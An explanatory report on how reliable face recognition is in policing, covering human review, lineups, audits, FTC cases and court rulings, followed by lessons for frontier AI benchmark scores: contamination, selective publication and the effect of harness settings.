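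Nobody knows how many wrongful arrests from false matches have gone uncounted. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) drew on records of more than 1,000 investigations in 15 states and found that police routinely failed to tell defendants they had used the software. As of January 2025, only seven states had laws that explicitly required disclosure. Defendants who don't know about a search can't challenge it, and an innocent person who accepts a plea bargain may never be counted.

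The number of searches is also unknown. Most American police departments do not have to report their use of face recognition, and few keep records of it. Clearview AI has told potential investors that 3,100 police departments use its tools, but that figure does not show how often they search. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be about one for every 6,700 searches if police had made 100,000 searches, and one for every 670,000 if they had made ten million. If only one in ten wrongful arrests is publicly known, both rates would be ten times higher.

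For the same reason, the cases can't show how much more often the technology harms Black people. Seven of the eight people in the Post's cases were Black, which fits NIST's finding that many algorithms produce more false positives for Black faces. But police may also search for Black suspects more often, and Black people may be overrepresented in mugshot galleries. To separate these explanations, researchers would need records of who police searched for, who was in the galleries, and who was arrested.

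Britain has a better count of searches, but not of mistakes. Police ran more than half a million searches of the national database between 2018 and 2024, and by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from them. If there really were none, the true rate would probably be below one in 167,000 searches. But that estimate assumes forces notice and report their own errors.

Police credit face recognition with helping to solve many difficult cases, including the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, which led to more than 1,200 convictions. Federal investigators in that case also gathered phone location data and social media posts, so a false match was less likely to go unnoticed. The convictions show that a face recognition search can start a sound investigation, but they don't show how many convictions depended on a search or how many other searches led to the wrong person.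 Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University told the Post that nobody had independently tested the technology as police typically use it, with poor images and an officer choosing one face from a list.

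## How often do human reviewers catch a false match?

Police forces and vendors often respond to concerns about false matches by saying that a trained person checks every result. Researchers have tested people on separate parts of the police process, such as comparing two photographs, searching a list of candidates and choosing from a lineup.

### How well do people match unfamiliar faces?

People recognise familiar faces well, which may lead them to overestimate their skill with strangers. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), 30 Australian passport officers compared students at their desks with photographs on a screen. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else and rejected 6% of the genuine ones. Real fraud would probably be harder to spot, because these photographs were only days old and each false one came from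 a group of just 17 people, which limited the choice of lookalikes.

The passport officers scored 79% on a standard face matching test, about the same as the general population's 81%, though nearly all had taken a short course in comparing faces feature by feature. Longer service did not make them more accurate, perhaps because officers rarely find out whether their decisions were right.

Searching a list is harder. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues used Cognitec software to find the eight faces most like a passport applicant's among more than a million passport photographs. In half the lists, they replaced one of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to find the applicant or decide that nobody matched. Students got 48% of the lists right, and so did passport staff who checked such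 lists every day. Specialist facial examiners got 69% right, though only seven took part. They chose the wrong person less often than the other groups did, but missed the applicant about as often.

Examiners normally have much longer than 18 seconds. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave 57 examiners three months and their usual tools to compare 20 difficult pairs. The score was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance of rating a random same-person pair as more alike than a random different-person pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The median examiner scored 0.93, the median student 0.68, and the best of four algorithms 0.96.

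Examiners gave the strongest "same person" rating in only 0.9% of their judgements of pairs that showed different people. But they leaned at least slightly towards "same person" in 62 of 456 such judgements (14%), according to their full answers, reprinted in *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* (Aggadi, Moreton and Busey, 2026). For two of the eight different-person pairs, about a quarter of examiners leaned that way.

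Averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's scores gave a median AUC of 1.0, better than either alone and better than averaging two examiners. This is the best evidence for combining people and software, but it may not apply to police searches, where the software has already selected each candidate for a high score. Adding that score to the reviewer's opinion therefore provides much less information than it did in this test, where the algorithm had not chosen the pairs.

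### Why the remaining errors are the hardest

In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, a study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested people on real mistakes from commercial software. The researchers ran four algorithms on good-quality photographs of about 2,090 people and found pairs of different people whose similarity scores were high enough to produce a false match. They grouped these pairs by the strictest threshold each would pass, then took the three highest-scoring pairs from each group.

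The reviewers were 801 volunteers without training in face comparison. Each saw 12 pairs of faces from one algorithm, nine of different people and three of the same person, without any score or verdict. The table shows how often they judged different people to be the same person. The middle figure is an estimate from the paper's other statistics.

| False match rates of the thresholds | False matches that reviewers accepted |
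|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% |

A stricter threshold removes the strangers who look least alike and leaves the closest lookalikes for the reviewer. At the strictest setting, reviewers' detection rate fell from about 92% to 79%, so the share of false matches they missed more than doubled. Edakoth and colleagues incorrectly write that the detection rate itself fell by more than half.

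A strict threshold is still safer for a given set of comparisons. Among ten million comparisons of strangers, a false match rate of one in 1,000 produces 10,000 false matches, and a rate of one in 100,000 produces 100. If reviewers accepted 8.5% of the 10,000 and 21% of the 100, they would miss 850 false matches at the lenient threshold and 21 at the strict one.

False matches become harder for reviewers to catch as the gallery grows. To keep the same number of false positives per search, the operator must raise the threshold. The reviewer then sees as many innocent people as before, but they look more like the person in the probe image. Without a threshold, a larger gallery also fills the ranked list with closer lookalikes.

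Better software can make reviewers less accurate. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* cites an experiment by Clothier and colleagues in which candidate lists from newer algorithms made reviewers worse both at finding the right person and at rejecting lists without that person. It also cites an experiment by Heyer and colleagues in which longer lists led to more false alarms and fewer correct choices.

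The choice of algorithm may also affect how often reviewers catch a false match. At the strictest setting, Edakoth and colleagues' statistics imply that reviewers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two algorithms, but 29% from another. All four algorithms rejected at most 1% of genuine matches, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this difference. But each algorithm supplied only three pairs at that setting, so one unusual pair could have a large effect.

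Reviewers also failed to recognise a third of the genuine matches, even though the software had scored them higher than any false match. A police force that discarded every candidate its reviewers doubted would lose many correct leads. The high proportion of strangers in the test may have made people more likely to answer "different".

### What happens when a lookalike enters a lineup?

If the reviewer accepts a lookalike, police may show that person's photograph to a witness. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* tested this step with 104 students at the University of Notre Dame. Each completed six lineups, all based on police mugshots of Black men. Before each lineup, the student studied a photograph of the "culprit" and sorted eight others by whether they showed him or another man, until all eight were sorted correctly.

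After a one-minute break, the student saw six photographs one at a time and said whether each showed the culprit. Five showed fillers, people known to be innocent whom police add to a lineup. The other showed the suspect, who was either the culprit or the stranger ArcFace had ranked most similar to him in a gallery.

| Photograph in the suspect's place | Chose that photograph | Chose a filler | Chose nobody |
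|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% |
| Closest stranger among 500 images | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Closest stranger among 5,000 images | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Closest stranger among about 24,000 images | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

Police know that a witness who picks a filler is wrong, but a witness who picks the lookalike seems to confirm their suspicion. With the largest gallery, students chose the lookalike 2.4 times as often as the average filler. Such a lineup is unfair to an innocent suspect even if the officer runs it correctly.

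These results also show that a witness's choice can be weak evidence. Students chose the culprit 54.9% of the time and the lookalike from the largest gallery 20.2% of the time, so they were only 2.7 times as likely to choose a guilty suspect as an innocent one. Statisticians call this number a likelihood ratio. If there was a 10% chance beforehand that the search had found the culprit, the witness's choice would raise it to about 23%. With a lookalike from the gallery of 500, the likelihood ratio was 6.7 and the chance would rise to about 43%.

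A lineup is more useful when evidence other than a face search led police to the suspect. An innocent man found through a phone record, for example, has no particular reason to resemble the culprit. A face search selects people for their resemblance, so a chance likeness may cause the software, the reviewer and the witness to make the same mistake.

The effect of gallery size is less certain than the danger of lookalikes. Results for 500 and 5,000 images were almost the same, so the evidence for an effect comes from the largest gallery, with 24,000 images, where students chose the lookalike in 21 of 104 lineups. That gallery came from a later release of the mugshot collection. The lookalikes' average similarity to the culprit rose by only 0.07 when the gallery grew tenfold to 5,000, but by 0.16 when it grew about fivefold to 24,000. Some other difference between the releases, or a few men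 listed under two identities, might explain part of the larger rise.

The researchers also conclude that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence for this is weak. Average confidence was 5.8 out of 10 with 500 images, 5.4 with 5,000 and 6.2 with 24,000, and only the difference between the last two was significant. These averages also include students who chose a filler.

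Police galleries can be more than 1,000 times larger than the largest one in this experiment, so their lookalikes may resemble the culprit much more closely. Real witnesses may also have seen the culprit only briefly, whereas these students had studied several photographs minutes earlier. For both reasons, actual lineups could be less reliable, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Does seeing the software's verdict change the reviewer's mind?

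In police work, reviewers usually know that the software has selected a face, and they may also see its score or rank. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how such information influenced 343 volunteers. Some saw pairs of faces with no label, while the others saw each pair with the label "same person" or "different people". The researchers assigned these labels without regard to whether the faces actually matched.

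Volunteers mistook strangers for the same person 19% of the time when the faces had no label, 25% when they were labeled "same person", and 17% when they were labeled "different people". The labels changed how much resemblance volunteers required before calling two faces a match, but didn't make them worse at telling faces apart.

The effect was just as large when volunteers believed the verdict came from a person. So a second reviewer who knows the first reviewer's choice, as in Robert Williams's case, is not an independent check.

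Accurate software can still help an average person. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two to ten seconds and asked whether they matched. Participants then saw the answer from simulated software, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 65% to 79%, so they would have done better by always following the software.

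Participants were also poor at catching the software's errors. When the software was wrong, their accuracy fell by 31% to 45% after they saw its answer, depending on how long they had seen the faces. They had first answered on their own, and many then abandoned a correct answer.

People can miss even obvious errors. *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) tested software that was made to fail only on the pairs people normally find easiest, and participants still often failed to correct it. Difficult images may increase the software's influence. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that the software's decisions swayed people more when the faces were masked.

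Most participants in these experiments were untrained and answered within seconds or minutes. A specialist with days to examine a photograph may be less influenced by the software, but these studies don't show whether that is true.

### What can make review more reliable?

Human reviewers will probably catch most false matches when they compare good photographs carefully without seeing the software's verdict. Even then, untrained people missed about one in five of the closest lookalikes. None of these experiments tested police operators comparing blurred stills with candidates from a gallery of millions, so police have no measured catch rate for that job.

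Calling a reviewer "trained" means little unless police say what the training was and how well the reviewer scored afterwards. Specialist examiners outperform novices, but the passport officers' short course and years of practice did not help. Natural ability also varies widely. Passport staff and examiners in the 2015 candidate-list test scored from 20% to 85%. Police could choose reviewers by testing them, then monitor their accuracy by slipping known matches and known lookalikes into their daily work.

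Some police forces use "super-recognisers", people with an unusual natural talent for recognising faces. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* found them highly accurate, but also fast, confident and inclined to answer "same person". Forensic examiners were slower and more cautious, which is safer when a wrong answer can lead to an arrest.

In a blind review, the reviewer would not see scores, ranks or a colleague's choice. Howard and colleagues suggest that examiners could decide independently of the algorithm and let a third party combine the results. Police would need to keep the reviewer's first answer, since participants in Hua and colleagues' experiment often changed theirs. Blind review would reduce the pressure to agree, but lookalikes would still be hard to tell apart.

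An examiner's report can also overstate what the comparison proves. Aggadi and colleagues calculated likelihood ratios from examiners' answers in several tests. The highest ratio in any test was 506, and the highest in the test by Phillips and colleagues was about 27. On one professional scale, "strong support" means a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000. The tests contained many difficult pairs, so easier cases might justify stronger wording. But these ratios don't account for a search that has picked the closest face from millions.

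To rule out a lookalike, police need evidence before the lineup that doesn't depend on the face. American Psychological Association guidelines recommend that police have evidence-based grounds for suspicion before putting anyone in a lineup, and an Indiana law that took effect in 2026 requires evidence beyond the face recognition result.

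## What have audits changed?

An audit of face recognition can change the software, vendors' claims about it, or the rules for its use. The evidence is clearest for changes to the software, because researchers repeated one audit after the companies it tested had seen their results.

### The companies that Gender Shades named

Gender Shades, published in 2018, tested gender-guessing software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. The researchers sent the companies the paper in December 2017, about two months before publishing it with the companies' names. IBM released a new version of its software 66 days later, and the other two did so after about 190 days.

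In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same portraits of members of parliament through the new versions in August 2018. They also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, a small company, which Gender Shades had not covered. The table shows the overall error rates and the gap, in percentage points, between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates.

| Company | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
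|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | 6.6% | no test | 22.5 |
| Amazon | 8.7% | no test | 31.4 |

Every company's software had its highest error rate on darker-skinned women. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4% of them in 2018, about the same share as IBM's and Face++'s had the year before.

The audit probably caused much of the improvement, since IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates. But nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so we can't tell whether they improved more slowly than the others or started from a worse position.

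IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its copy of the test, whereas Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0% in their retest. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence.

### Did the companies fix only what the audit tested?

A company could pass a repeated audit by tuning its software to that one test. The researchers had not shared the test portraits with the companies, but the paper contained enough information for a company to rebuild the set.

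In October 2019, Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on a different set of photographs, 1,600 pictures of 80 celebrities (*Saving Face*, 2020). When the software guessed gender, the gap between the best and worst groups was 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, but 19.1 for Clarifai, which no public audit had covered before. Microsoft's improvement therefore wasn't limited to the parliamentary portraits. Amazon seems to have improved a great deal after "Actionable Auditing" named it, although the two tests used different pictures.

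Contamination may have inflated all three companies' results, because each sold software that recognised celebrities by name. It doesn't easily explain why Clarifai did so much worse than the others.

The same software also guessed people's ages, a task that the earlier audits had not covered. The gaps were 29.5 points for Microsoft and 29.1 for Amazon, and darker-skinned women were again the worst served. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may encourage companies to fix only the tasks that auditors test. This is plausible, but there were only 20 celebrities in each group, and nobody had measured these gaps before the audits. Clarifai's gap was smaller, at 11.2 points, but its software guessed barely half of all ages correctly, even with an eight-year margin.

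The celebrity test also asked software to name the person in each picture, which is one form of face recognition. The gaps between groups were 3.9 points for Microsoft, 6.7 for Amazon and 10.5 for Clarifai. But neither study measured how often software falsely matches strangers, and NIST still found large differences between groups in that error in late 2019. Microsoft later removed its classifiers of "sensitive attributes" and made new customers apply for access to face recognition.

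### When a regulator checks the claims

NIST's public results helped the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) bring a deceptive advertising case against IntelliVision, whose software let people unlock home security systems with their faces. In its complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the FTC alleged that the company had advertised "zero gender or racial bias" and told trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market.

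IntelliVision had submitted algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023. Their error rates differed by sex and region of birth, and as of December 2023 none ranked among the 100 best for false non-match rate. The FTC also alleged that the company had trained its software on about 100,000 people, not the "millions of faces" it advertised, and had used technology to create variants of those people's pictures.

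The FTC announced a settlement with IntelliVision in December 2024 and finalised the order the next month. The order bars the company from misrepresenting its software's accuracy or its performance across genders, ethnicities and skin tones. According to Quartz, the company must also support its claims with "competent and reliable" testing.

Quartz also found a company fact sheet that claimed accuracy "as high as +99%". The FTC's complaint did not challenge that figure. NIST's results are so close together that the figure could be true even of an algorithm outside the top 100. The FTC could use NIST's results to disprove a claim about rank, but a vague percentage with no operating point is much harder to disprove.

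From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing. The FTC (2023) alleged that Rite Aid never tested the software's accuracy or asked its first vendor about testing, and that this vendor's contract disclaimed any responsibility for misidentification. Rite Aid told staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the photographs they used were often poor.

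One person's entry on the watchlist produced more than 900 alerts in five days, at over 130 shops across the country. Between December 2019 and July 2020, more than 5,000 alerts came from shops over 100 miles from the one that had created the matching watchlist entry. In one case the software matched a Black woman to a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Staff called the police and asked her to leave before they realised the mistake. Employees recorded thousands of false alerts, but the company generally didn't track outcomes, so nobody can calculate what share of its alerts were false.

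Under the settlement, the FTC banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms it had built from them. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said they concerned a pilot in a limited number of shops, according to Claims Journal's *Rite Aid Banned from Facial Recognition Tech Use For 5 Years* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that the company had already stopped using the technology in July 2020, after a Reuters investigation and more than three years before the regulator acted.

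### Clearview's 100%

In October 2019 Clearview AI, which sells police a search engine for faces on the web, commissioned a three-person panel to test its software. The company's lawyer sent the panel's report to a US senator in May 2020 (Ekeland, 2020). According to the report, the panel searched 2.8 billion images for 834 members of Congress and the California and Texas legislatures. It checked the top two results for each person, found no mistakes and rated the software "100% accurate".

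Clearview's panel said it had used "the same basic methodology" as the ACLU's 2018 test of Amazon's software. But the ACLU counted how often members of Congress matched strangers' arrest photographs, while the panel searched for politicians in a collection that contained pictures of them. The panel's result is a true positive identification rate (TPIR) for famous people with good photographs. It could not calculate a false positive rate because it ran no non-mated searches, which are searches for people who are not in the collection.

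Jacob Snow, an ACLU lawyer, raised this objection with Haskins and Mac of BuzzFeed News, asking what happens when police search for someone who isn't in the database. Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, replied that the test was harder than the ACLU's because the gallery was over 100,000 times larger. The larger gallery does make the hit rate more impressive, but the false positive rate is still missing.

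The panel members were a former chief judge of New York, an artificial intelligence researcher and an urban policy analyst, none of whom appeared to have expertise in face recognition. After the ACLU complained, Clearview removed the organisation's name from its website in January 2020, but it continued to cite the panel's review as proof of accuracy.

### The halts on police sales

In June 2020, during the protests after the police killing of George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each limited sales of face recognition. IBM said it would stop offering "general purpose" face recognition. Amazon suspended police use for a year, and Microsoft's president said the company would not sell the technology to American police until a national law governed it (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*).

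The audits had given campaigners evidence to use against these companies, and an ACLU letter from Amazon shareholders had cited Gender Shades. But the evidence about Amazon had been public for well over a year, and the company had defended its sales. The timing suggests the protests were the immediate cause.

Three years later IBM signed a £54.7 million contract with the UK Home Office for a system that would include face matching for police. Wilding reported in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that the company saw no conflict with its promise, because the system would search stored photographs and could not accept video. But in 2020 IBM had described one-to-many searching as the type of facial recognition most likely to be used for mass surveillance and racial profiling.

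Amazon extended its suspension indefinitely and told Wilding in 2023 that it was still in force. A former employee has alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold the service to UK police anyway, and Amazon denies this, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*. Microsoft extended its restrictions in 2024 by barring police worldwide from using its service for real-time recognition on mobile cameras in uncontrolled settings, Biometric Update reported.

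American police could still buy face recognition from other companies, such as NEC and ROC. Clearview claimed more than 600 police customers in early 2020 and later claimed about five times as many.

### What the courts required

In Britain, a lawsuit led to audits. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued South Wales Police over its live face recognition cameras, and in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that their use breached privacy rights and equality law. The force had given officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where, and had not done enough to check whether the software was biased. It paused its use of the cameras and later joined the Metropolitan Police in commissioning the National Physical Laboratory's tests. It has since resumed using the cameras.

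The Metropolitan Police won the next major case in April 2026. Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, had argued that the force's policy still gave officers too much discretion. Officers had stopped Thompson near London Bridge after the software matched him to a picture of his brother. Even a strict threshold may not exclude such a close lookalike.

According to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026), the judges found that the September 2024 policy had corrected the faults identified in the Bridges case. It allows live cameras only in crime or missing-person hotspots, for protective security at places such as major events, or where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior officers to authorise deployments.

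The ruling is not evidence that the cameras are accurate or fair. The judges said they were not concerned with the technology's merits as a policing tool and refused to admit expert reports on its reach and effectiveness. Thompson and Carlo had not challenged the policy's proportionality or brought a claim under the equality duty that helped Bridges win. Page (2026) argues that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reported on the day of the ruling that an appeal would follow.

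Under the 2024 settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit, Detroit police may not arrest someone based solely on a face recognition result, or on a witness choosing that person from a lineup that followed directly from one. They need independent evidence linking a suspect to the crime before they hold a lineup. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's risks and to review every case since 2017 in which police had used it to obtain an arrest warrant. Researchers could use a review like this to count mistakes among a known number of cases, which they can't do with the public list of wrongful arrests.

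### State laws and the use of test scores

Some American states require police to disclose their use of face recognition, and Indiana requires evidence beyond a face recognition match before a lineup. Raji and colleagues noted in 2020 that several proposed laws would have made results from Gender Shades or NIST a condition for approving the technology. They warned against treating a narrow test as proof of safety.

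Similarly, a 2022 Virginia law required police software to have scored at least 98% "true positives" on a relevant set of NIST photographs, with minimal differences between groups. But a true positive rate means little without a false positive rate, as the tests of Britain's police software showed.

### When police can overrule an audit

An audit has less effect when the police can decide for themselves how to respond. British police chiefs kept their stricter threshold for only a month before the reversal that Wilding and Boffey uncovered. Outsiders could not object because the test results were still secret.

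Essex Police paused its live cameras, perhaps partly because a court had ruled against another force for failing to check for bias. Essex restarted them the next spring with a revised algorithm but the same match threshold.

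## Which lessons hold for capability scores of frontier AI models?

AI companies also advertise with percentages. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that its new model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark, 99.9% on a set of puzzle games, and 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra is a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available.

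Most capability scores are the share of tasks that a model completes correctly. They usually involve no match threshold, so they have no direct counterpart to the trade-off between false matches and misses. Other problems from face recognition do recur: test questions leak into training data, companies choose which results to publish, and test settings can change a score by tens of points.

### Leaked questions

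Language models learn from huge collections of text, which can include published benchmarks and their answers. In November, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for such leaks in four Chinese base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet to act as chatbots. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of these were in the input. Two models reproduced a coding problem, including its original typo, "examble".

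Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base model reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, and 80% of those in GSM8K, a school mathematics test. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, giving no credit for any question that model had reproduced.

| Base model | Reported average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 85.2 | 68.6 |
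| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

Baidu's model fell from first place to last. Its true ability probably lies between the two figures, because it could have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. The method can also miss leaks, since a model may not reproduce every question it trained on.

Leaked test questions don't always change the order of models. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared the scores of 47 older public models on original questions and on reworded ones, which a model can't answer by recalling the exact text. The two rankings were almost identical, and no model moved more than three places. But when Xiao and Cheng added models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions,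 one of them fell 17 places on the reworded version of GSM8K. A ranking stays about the same if every model has seen about as much of the test as its rivals, which was not true of the four base models.

Coding benchmarks have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix 500 real bugs from public software projects, and the fixes are public too. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could recall some of the original fixes or the exact wording of some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

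### What private questions can prevent

Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps most of its FrontierMath problems private. The problems are original and typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. A weakness of this arrangement is that OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to part of it. In the original version of Tier 4, the hardest set, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, and Epoch held back the other 20.

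The problems that Epoch held back from OpenAI can be used to check for an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. Cheating would have produced the opposite pattern. The result gives no sign of an advantage, but the difference was not statistically significant, so a small advantage is still possible.

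Test material is harder to keep private for AI models than for face recognition software. NIST runs developers' software on its own computers, while an outside tester of a closed AI model usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers. Hidden material can also leak in ways nobody has explained. In a replication of an earlier audit, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* asked the model Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions for a music task. The model gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden grading tests checked, although the task never mentioned them.

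Another defence is to write new questions. OpenAI worried that models had learned about old software flaws in training, so it built a second version of its attack test from flaws of the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original and 39% on the new version, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Having seen the old flaws in training may explain some of the drop, but the newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit.

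### Choosing which score to publish

On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, much like those in chess. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many unreleased versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

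Picking the best of many results raises the published score even if the versions are equally good, because each rating is partly luck. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is a 95% margin and the errors follow a bell curve, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average.

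The versions a company tests are not identical, so the one that scores highest may also be a better model. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, they scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models scored in between. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference between the versions, but the higher score is more likely to be too high than too low.

The companies with the most models on the site also received the most data on what its visitors ask and prefer. In an experiment, raising the share of this data in a model's training from zero to 70% lifted its win rate on a closely related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. Many of the paper's researchers, including its lead author, work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, so they have an interest in the outcome. However, anyone could repeat the experiment with identical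 copies of a model. The researchers recommended that the site permanently publish every score, as NIST does with the algorithms it tests.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzle game benchmark ARC-AGI-3, comes closer to NIST's practice. It tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each of two technical setups and published all 12 scores with their costs. In its announcement, OpenAI gives only the highest score, 99.9%, and notes that its scores are "the maximum at any effort".

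### The operating point of a language model

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules as it plays. The software around the model, called a harness, passes it each new screen and carries out its moves. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. These are the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

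| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with retained reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The same model scored from 17.5% to 99.9% on the same games. Effort level hardly mattered with the second harness, but the choice of harness made a difference of at least 35 points at every effort level. A capability score means little without the harness and effort level used, just as a face recognition result means little without its threshold.

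Tools also affect scores. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* compared repeated runs of several models. ChatGPT Agent, the only one with web search, solved 14 problems that none of the others solved.

Another setting is the number of attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in SRE-Bench, a test of working out what compiled software does, on its first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% on its first attempt and 68.7% within four. If a model had the same independent chance p of solving every task on each attempt, its success rate within k attempts would be

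1 − (1 − p)^k

For GPT-5.6 Sol, that gives 1 − 0.441⁴, or about 96%, far above the actual 68.7%. The formula fails because the trials aren't independent, which can also make the gallery formula fail in face recognition. A model that fails a task once will often fail it again. The score for several attempts is useful to someone who can easily check each answer, such as a programmer with good tests, but someone who has to act on the first answer needs the score for one attempt.

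### Success half the time, or four times in five

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, makes the required success rate part of its measure. It pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the professionals took. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% time horizon is defined the same way. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode with a METR researcher.

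A horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours, and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. The odds are then even at two hours, two to one at one hour and four to one at 30 minutes:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours |
| 80% | 30 minutes |
| 90% | 13 minutes |
| 99% | just over 1 minute |

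These figures are invented, and METR fits a separate curve to each agent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Rare errors are similarly hard to measure in face recognition tests with too few people. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so the required success rate strongly affects how capable a model looks but hardly affects the estimated speed of progress.

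A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks near the length of its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The average doesn't reliably predict performance on a particular task, much as an average false match rate doesn't reliably predict the rate for a particular group of people.

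METR's tests can also have too few difficult tasks. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

### Do benchmarks measure what they name?

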